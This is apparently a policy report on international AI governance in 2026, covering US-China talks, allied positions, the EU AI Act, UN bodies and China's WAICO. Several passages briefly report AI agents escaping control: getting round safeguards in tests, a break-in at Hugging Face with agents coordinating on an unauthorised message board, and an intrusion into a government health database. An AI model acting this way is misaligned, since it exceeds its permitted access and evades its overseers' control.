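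Washington has practical reasons to prefer talks with one country. In such talks it can help choose the subjects, refuse anything it dislikes and leave whenever it wants. No other government gets a vote, and there are no permanent staff who might seek wider powers. China is also the only country whose models come close to America's, so a deal between the two would cover most of the world's frontier AI. A United Nations body would include many governments that have no such models and want other things, such as easier access to the technology.

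But the administration held these views throughout 2025 without opening talks. Alarm about AI incidents explains the change better. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* quotes someone who had advised Trump's transition team to continue the Biden-era dialogue. This person said the team had not seemed particularly interested, but "that's all changed in the past few weeks". By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the Washington summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The American request also fits this explanation, because a government worried about accidents would want a way to report them.

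Alarm cannot fully explain the talks. Trump's visit to Beijing gave the two governments a convenient occasion to begin, and much of the evidence about Mythos comes from unnamed officials. Six months after the summit, the governments had still not announced a working channel, which is slow if alarm was driving them.

Trade helps to explain who runs the talks. In 2024, China seemed to treat the AI dialogue partly as a "cooperation pillar" that would steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised way to manage risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington has since moved closer to the Chinese approach by giving the subject to the treasury secretary, who discusses it alongside tariffs. This makes the dialogue a useful sign of good relations at a summit, but a trade dispute could close the incident channel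 when the two governments would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

The administration has also shown some inconsistency, mostly about guardrails. In September, Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, while Bessent was arranging a system of warnings with Beijing. By November, Trump was also talking about joint guardrails. These statements are hard to read as one settled policy, and Chinese officials may wonder whether Bessent can deliver what he proposes.

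Washington can negotiate with Beijing and reject global rules without contradiction, but the two positions could conflict if the talks succeed. Cantwell and her colleagues wrote that guardrails agreed by the United States and China would become a global standard, which they saw as a reason to negotiate. Kratsios wants to prevent almost exactly that outcome. The conflict is most likely to arise over Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. If the two countries with the most advanced models adopted the same tests, other governments would probably use them too, making them a global standard in practice.

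## Where do other Western governments differ from Washington and from one another?

Kratsios does not want the talks with Beijing to grow into global governance of AI, but several American allies would welcome that. The European Commission and Canada want an international body to oversee the most advanced models. France wants democracies to agree on common standards. Britain has stayed closer to Washington without ruling out work on governance.

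Western governments disagree mostly about regulation and about how far allies can safely depend on American companies. They disagree less about China than Vance's warning in Paris might suggest, because most allies share Washington's distrust of Chinese technology and Washington now talks to Beijing too.

In June 2026, three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, the Trump administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off worldwide without advance notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). The complete shutdown did not last, since Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable, but it showed allies how quickly they could lose access and made their dependence on American AI a much more urgent subject.

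### What each government wants

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive set of binding AI rules of any Western power, and EU institutions want international rules as well. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, according to a Politico report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

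The Commission also backed an appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards during tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. By the next day, the leaders of 21 countries had joined the call for compulsory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But fewer than a third of EU members supported the appeal, so the Commission had gone further than most of its member governments. The economist García Herrero counted only eight in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026).

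France is bound by the AI Act and wants regulation beyond Europe, though President Macron's immediate plan leaves out most of the world. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), the official text of his closing remarks at Evian, he proposed a platform for democracies to set common standards and share information about security, partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. That is a considerable change from February 2025, when he hosted a summit whose declaration China signed. He still deals with Beijing on other subjects, and the week before Evian he brought China into a video conference on economic imbalances with the G7 and its partners.

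Macron has also been the sharpest critic of American control over access. He said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order against Anthropic "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany was more conciliatory. According to The National (2026), he told reporters at Evian that he hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government", that the new technologies should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up. Germany acts mainly through the EU and the G7 on rules and international bodies, and its position on China also appears mostly in joint texts. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as China did, but at Evian it agreed with the other G7 leaders to address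 "the risk of technology leakage".

Britain has no law as broad as the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests models, sometimes jointly with the American government, but does not regulate them. Britain made the same choices as Washington on the Paris and New Delhi declarations, and it joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, before the EU did. But Britain has not adopted Washington's objection to governance as such. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 12 November, covers international governance as well as computing power, defence and AI security. The choice of partner also suggests that Britain was not avoiding the subject, since Norway had launched the call for compulsory testing with Finland less than two months earlier.

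Britain is also willing to regulate American technology companies. In June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a ban on social media for children under 16, which affects Instagram and Snapchat as well as TikTok.

Canada has gone furthest in dealing with China directly. Prime Minister Mark Carney met Xi on 17 November 2026, two days before Trump did. Canada said they agreed to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney reportedly proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The next day, at the APEC summit, he urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

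Carney's government has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018 and which coordinates financial regulators through non-binding recommendations. A similar body for AI could be useful without a treaty, but only if governments were willing to follow its advice. Canada also supported a proposal from Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a US-led coalition to set international rules, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Carney evidently sees no conflict between working with American companies and talking to Xi.

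| | Binding rules | International bodies | Dealing with China over AI | Reliance on American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | AI Act, partly delayed | Want an agreement and a monitoring body | Sign voluntary texts with China, coordinate chip supply with the US | Want access now and European alternatives later |
| France | AI Act, plus international regulation | A platform for democracies | Keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes | Openly critical, funding its own industry |
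| Germany | AI Act | Works through the EU and G7 | Mostly through joint texts | Wants coordination with Washington while Europe catches up |
| Britain | No equivalent of the AI Act | Open to work on governance | Signs voluntary texts, coordinates chip supply with the US | Close cooperation on testing |
| Canada | No equivalent of the AI Act | Proposes a Technology Stability Board | Direct talks with Xi | Builds its own infrastructure, supports a US-led coalition |

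### The quarrel over the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, including losing control of a model. These rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

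Most of the leading models are American, so much of the burden of European rules falls on American companies. In Paris, Vance had attacked European technology laws, and other officials have complained about Europe's approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over software and AI, according to Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, said Washington was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify for Pax Silica membership.

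The EU has since delayed part of the law. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. HaystackID (2026), a legal technology company, reported that the European Parliament approved a version of this by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June 2026, the second day of the Evian summit, and that national governments gave final approval on 29 June. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

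The delay gave Washington less than it might appear to. The AI Act's bans, its rules for general-purpose models and its penalties all remain, so the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the delay as neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. On 2 August 2026, nine days after the delay became law, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The EU has begun enforcing the rules that matter most to American AI laboratories, while easing those that reach furthest into its own economy, which affect hospitals, employers and manufacturers.

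American pressure probably encouraged the delay but is unlikely to have been the main cause. The Commission proposed the delay a month before Washington launched Pax Silica, so it cannot have been a condition of joining. Europeans also had their own reasons. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described the EU as already turning from regulation towards innovation, partly out of legitimate concern that restrictive rules could leave it behind.

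Enforcement has also been cautious. The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for it, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk. According to the same report, it was unclear whether the law covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because it generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from Merz's party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

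*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The answers should help show whether the Act gives Europe any real influence over laboratories in California. The US government will have little reason to object if the Commission only collects the answers.

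### Evian and the "trusted partners"

At the G7 summit in Evian on 15–17 June 2026, the allies' most pressing request to Washington was for access to American models. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a possible exemption from the ban with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Diplomats told Reuters that a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, might get access to American frontier models (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

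Access to Mythos had become a security question because the model can find flaws in computer code, which helps defenders as well as attackers. An American bank that wrote its own payment software could have Mythos search the code for weaknesses, while a French bank would have to hope that its staff found them before a criminal obtained a similar model. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time of the summit, and the EU was asking for access to study the model's implications. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that the French worried about energy, water, communications and health networks for the same reason. Allies without access also lose the few months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

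Washington had reason to be cautious. Every additional user of a dangerous model might misuse it, and Chinese companies were already reaching Claude through fraudulent accounts. Some Europeans sympathised, including Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn. He said American officials "were pushed and forced to take action" because Anthropic itself had advertised how good its models were at finding vulnerabilities. But these risks justify careful vetting better than a ban based on nationality. A British government laboratory is much less likely to leak a model's abilities to China than an American reseller with false customer records is.

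The allies used Washington's worry about China to argue for access. Sources told The National that "if you don't want China to catch up", the G7 countries should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations. Von der Leyen pointed out that American and European financial systems are connected, so a successful attack on one could hurt the other.

The leaders put little of this in writing. Macron listed nine statements they adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, but none was mainly about frontier AI. In the economic statement, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to continue discussing the risks and opportunities of frontier AI models. They also asked a group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate" and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies. The statement does not mention trusted partners.

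Bitter quotes a broader promise to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models. The promise is not in the economic statement and may come from the leaders' text on protecting children online. Macron said the leaders had also agreed to work on his platform for democracies, with ministers due to meet in September. His account is the main evidence that Trump accepted this, and it is unclear how much Trump accepted.

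American companies were closer to the allies than to their own government. At the leaders' lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and assess risks impartially. By proposing a US-led coalition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked for the kind of international rules Kratsios had rejected in New Delhi.

The declaration France secured in November deals with frontier models much more directly than the one Macron's government wrote for the 2025 summit. Governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn each other about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The signatories also acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Dutch government, *Paris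 Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Canada published the same text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

### Building alternatives to American AI

The drive for AI sovereignty began well before the order against Anthropic, which strengthened it by turning a theoretical danger into a real one. In September 2025, von der Leyen called European AI "essential for our future independence", according to Science Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. Two months later, France and Germany hosted a summit in Berlin and set up a task force to define digital sovereignty, as the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) reported.

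Washington's sales policy contributed to this. In *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued that the United States was treating allies "as customers rather than partners", and that its effort to export a complete set of American chips, networks and models was provoking a backlash. They campaign for stronger AI regulation, so they were unlikely to approve of the policy, but European and Canadian leaders' plans fit their account.

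The United States, the EU and Canada published rival plans within three days of each other in early June 2026. Scott (2026) compares them in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*. On 2 June, the White House ordered measures to limit harm from advanced models without imposing compulsory rules on their makers. The next day, the European Commission proposed support for European chip manufacturing, cloud computing and open-source software. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that run its hospitals and energy grids.

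Canada followed on 4 June with a national AI strategy built around public investment in computing infrastructure and closer alliances with other countries. It had formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance with Germany earlier in the year. Scott says the alliance led to a deal, announced in April, for the Canadian AI company Cohere to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. Such a merger gives both countries a larger supplier outside the United States and China, with more customers to share the cost of developing models. The EU made agreements with South Korea and Brazil in June for similar reasons.

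These alliances offer some protection against another sudden ban. A hospital that runs a Cohere model on Canadian or German computers could keep using it if Washington cut off Claude. But the hospital would have a weaker model, since the United States and China make all the strongest ones. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, seemed to accept this at Evian when he said democracies should aim to produce "also the second most capable AI", which would mean overtaking China, not the United States.

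Chips are a harder problem for Europe than models, because it makes too few advanced chips. The EU plans to spend €30 billion on seven large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, but many of their chips would probably be American designs. Global Times' *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, put the sum Europe needs at €500 billion or more. The newspaper has an interest in making Europe look weak. Still, €30 billion is less than a third of what private investors promised France alone in February 2025. EU leaders had planned to spend much of their 13 November summit in Dublin on AI, until Ukraine took over the agenda.

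### What allies share with Washington on China

Allies also worry about depending on Chinese technology. Scott describes governments from France to South Korea as trying to rely less on a few American companies without becoming equally reliant on China. Von der Leyen's argument about hospitals and energy grids applies at least as strongly to a Chinese supplier, since European governments have no alliance with Beijing. That puts European governments close to the American congressmen who want to keep Chinese models out of critical infrastructure.

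Pax Silica is the clearest example of cooperation against China, since Washington created it to coordinate AI chip supplies and export controls. Britain, Greece, Finland and Sweden joined before the European Commission signed for the whole EU. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published on 25 June, presents the initiative as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

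France objected to letting Washington decide which technology Europe runs on. It described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, but denied that it alone had held up the Commission's negotiations. The Commission thought Europe would have more influence inside the pact, which seems the better judgement as long as Europe cannot make enough chips itself.

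More governments objected when Washington tried to expand Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted members to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries complained of vague definitions, disputed the American wording on superintelligence and feared for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). These objections are mainly to American terms and do not suggest that Europeans wanted closer ties with China.

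Finland's position shows that a government can want both to limit China's access to chips and to have rules that bind American laboratories. It joined Pax Silica on its own, then helped launch the call for compulsory testing and international oversight.

### Watching the US-China talks from outside

Europeans' main complaint about the US-China dialogue is that it leaves them out. García Herrero called Europe part of an "N-2 group", meaning everyone except the two AI powers, and said it has "no seat at the AI table". Von der Leyen endorsed slower AI development on 16 September, and the Finnish-Norwegian call came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. García Herrero saw no sign that either had influenced the summit.

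The complaint is partly about status, but Europe also has a practical interest in the talks. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers told EU leaders that AI systems had attacked European computer networks after their developers lost control of them. If an American AI agent escaped into a German hospital's network, the US-China incident channel would not warn Berlin.

García Herrero is harsher about Europe's strategy. She notes that the AI Act already provides for incident reports and tests of dangerous models, but that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to copy it. She describes rules without leverage as "a customs regime for other people's technology". This somewhat underestimates the EU's leverage, because American companies want European customers and the Commission can restrict sales. But restricting sales would cut European hospitals and banks off from the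 models they were asking for at Evian. The EU can therefore threaten a small company more credibly than it can threaten the maker of the best model.

### How much of the split is about China

Most of the main disputes would probably exist even if China had no AI industry. American companies would still dislike the AI Act, and Kratsios would still reject international bodies. Washington would have less reason to restrict access to its models, but it might still worry about criminals using Mythos. Only Pax Silica would lose most of its purpose, and the allies' objections to it are more about American control than the treatment of China.

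Rivalry with China helps explain why Washington wants to protect its lead in AI and control its models, but it explains much less of the allies' resistance. The allies agree that advanced AI should stay out of authoritarian hands, and their contacts with Beijing now look modest beside Trump's three meetings with Xi in 2026. Carney's talks could cause real friction if they led Canada to share technical methods with China, but so far they have produced only a general promise to cooperate.

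Trade is difficult to separate from regulation because American companies must follow European AI rules to sell their products in Europe. The New York Times reported that the European Commission had not decided whether to tighten its rules, because of the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. American opposition therefore matters even when Washington makes no specific threat.

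The EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make a global agreement easier, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. A more sympathetic Congress might narrow the disagreement over regulation. It would do less about allies' dependence on American models, because they now know that a president can cut them off from the best ones in a day, and a later president could do the same.

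## What has happened to the international forums without American support?

The international forums on AI have continued without American support, and several have grown, but they have decided very little. At the United Nations, governments have created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. China has founded its own organisation. None of these bodies can stop an American company from training or releasing a model.

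The US refusal to support the international forums has weakened them and left the United States almost alone in a UN vote. China has not become the leader in any strong sense, because it too has stayed out of the most demanding safety proposals. European governments made most of those proposals, while China has concentrated on access to technology.

### The UN scientific panel

The signatories of the Paris declaration had promised to help start two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A UN advisory group had recommended both in September 2024 and modeled the panel on the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details.

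The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt the terms of reference for the two AI bodies without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). At the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. They were willing to stand alone that day but did not demand a vote on the AI bodies, so the administration seems to have hardened its position on those bodies after August 2025.

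The panel's 40 members summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution asks them for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, so they can present evidence to governments but not recommend policies.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* explains.

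The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list on 12 February 2026, eight days before Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The UN's summary of her speech does not mention China.

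The panel can only summarise research, so her complaint about regulation does not fit it well. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about what the panel's work might lead to, since a shared account of the risks would help other governments argue for shared rules.

Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, not out of sympathy for Washington. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to the nominee's links to Russian institutions, which included managing a leading state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea.

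The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The British delegate said its legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence, and urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China's delegate asked them to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In UN language, this means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they lack.

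The panel went ahead with its work despite the American vote. Its co-chairs, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.

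Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That protects the panel from some of the American criticism, but somebody else has to turn its findings into policy.

The panel can also respond to events, and in September 2026 it published an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A neutral account of an accident helps governments that have no direct contact with American laboratories, although the panel still depends on what companies choose to disclose.

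### The Global Dialogue

The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, and the United States stayed away. The day before, Kratsios had told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS found that only the United States pushed back, and contrasted this with Trump's first term, when the country endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for research and advice.

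The administration had already given its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to CSIS, the plan argued that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and were increasingly influenced by the Chinese Communist Party. One of the plan's aims was to counter that influence in international governance bodies.

The plan combines Washington's objection to international rules with its objection to China, but the two objections lead to different policies in a UN forum. A government that mainly wanted to limit Chinese influence there would normally attend, bring its allies and argue over the text. CSIS concluded that Kratsios wanted to minimise the role of such bodies altogether. American diplomats have since taken the same line elsewhere in the UN. *US Mission to the UN takes aim at human rights*, published by the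 disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records them as saying that no international body can impose governance regimes that constrain AI.

Microsoft and Meta departed from the US government's position by speaking at the launch, though Meta also encouraged other countries to follow America's AI Action Plan.

The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The United States took part this time, but at a low level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

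The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and governments did not negotiate rules in Geneva. At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and a 2030 deadline for running all AI data centres on renewable energy. Governments did not collectively adopt these proposals.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will control frontier AI, because most governments have no frontier developers to regulate and many are more worried about being left without the technology.

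They also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay cited international human rights law in their statements. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan, a close American ally, so the division was not simply between the West and everyone else. The three scholars think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

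The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel has a mandate until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At about the same time, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not block a renewal alone if other governments stayed united as they did over the panel. It could make a renewed Dialogue less useful by staying out or sending only a junior adviser.

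### September 2026 in New York

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In his address on 22 September, Trump rejected international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said that the people who had warned about global warming were now claiming AI would "kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He promised not to stifle a technology that he said would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

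The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the risks of frontier AI, including loss of control, though it had debated AI before. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, called the meeting. French diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

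Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* that he also asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

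Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he also argued that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Developers would then need official permission before going ahead, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. Trump had already ruled out licensing at home, so he was very unlikely to accept it from the UN. His order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and the order explicitly disclaims any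 licensing.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, worried more about power becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries. He said his team had used an open Chinese model during the break-in only because the safeguards on closed American models blocked the team's defensive work. Roytburg adds that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing regime that Amodei and Altman wanted. Vance had made a similar point in Paris. Amodei and Altman's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but the accidents they described are still real.

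Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so a binding measure could pass only if none of them opposed it. Their positions, mostly as Xinhua reported them, were far apart.

| Permanent member | Position at the session on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up a mechanism for global AI governance |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent; seek a single set of global standards through the G20 |
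| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Each country should decide its own controls; talks should be between governments and by consensus |
| United States | The risks do not justify a pause or new global governance structures |

Russia was closer to the United States than to France on who should write the rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more cooperative than Russia or the United States, but the solidarity and balance he supported are compatible with almost any policy.

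Britain's position was the most surprising, because it had made the same choices as Washington in Paris and New Delhi. It now favours a single set of global standards, which is very close to what Kratsios opposes. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the world could not ignore the AI companies' warnings "because they are right", and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

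Kratsios gave the Council the same warning about global governance that he gave about the talks with Beijing. Yet Bessent had just proposed incident notices to China, a two-country version of what Amodei and Altman requested. Washington accepted that governments need to be warned of accidents, but not that all governments should receive the warning through a common institution.

The session was a briefing and produced no common rules. Borenstein and Peltz quote Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, as saying the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but had not been "kicked out of the car yet".

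Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November to ask for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of checking their risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he is leaving after ten years in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. A new secretary-general who cared less about AI could let the Dialogue lapse even if the United States did nothing to end it.

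### Military AI and the A Coruña summit

The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military AI. Governments evidently prefer to discuss weapons in security forums, but this division is awkward when armies use commercial models. Guterres warned in November that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring.

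Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its voluntary principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and proper testing. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined.

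Support fell by about two-fifths between Seoul and A Coruña, after the change of government in Washington. American withdrawal may have made it easier for other countries to stay out, but the principles had also changed, so the numbers alone cannot establish the cause. China's refusal cannot have been a reaction to Trump, because China had already declined in Seoul, when Biden was president.

Nine months later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Both governments were apparently willing to tell each other something close to what they would not sign at the 85-country meeting in A Coruña. The A Coruña text is at least in writing, so other governments can quote it if a signatory ignores it.

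### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, at China's main AI conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, which is likely to have its headquarters in the city.

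No major Western democracy joined WAICO. Few African countries joined, which is a weakness for an organisation that China aims at the developing world. Specialists who met at Brookings shortly after the launch noticed few high-level signatories and described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The specialists were anonymous and came largely from Western policy circles, so they may have been quick to dismiss a Chinese project, but WAICO has not yet announced a decision that would prove them wrong.

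It appears to have little power. Chinese officials call it a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, and that description includes no authority to inspect laboratories, set compulsory standards or settle disputes. In that respect it is more like the UN Dialogue than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

It appeals to developing countries because it promises them technology. Chinese officials say they want to narrow an "intelligence gap" and help countries build their own AI, rather than keep the technology within an exclusive club. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as criticism of American export controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

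Pakistan's complaint is understandable. It cannot get enough advanced chips and saw Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, so it has reason to suspect that "safety" could be used against it. Chinese open-weight models offer a way around part of this lack of access.

A country does not have to join WAICO to download a Chinese model. Some specialists at Brookings thought that China had done more to build AI capacity in other countries by releasing models than by making diplomatic commitments. Membership would become more valuable if it brought things that are not free, such as computing power, training for engineers or help building data centres.

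### Has Washington handed leadership to Beijing?

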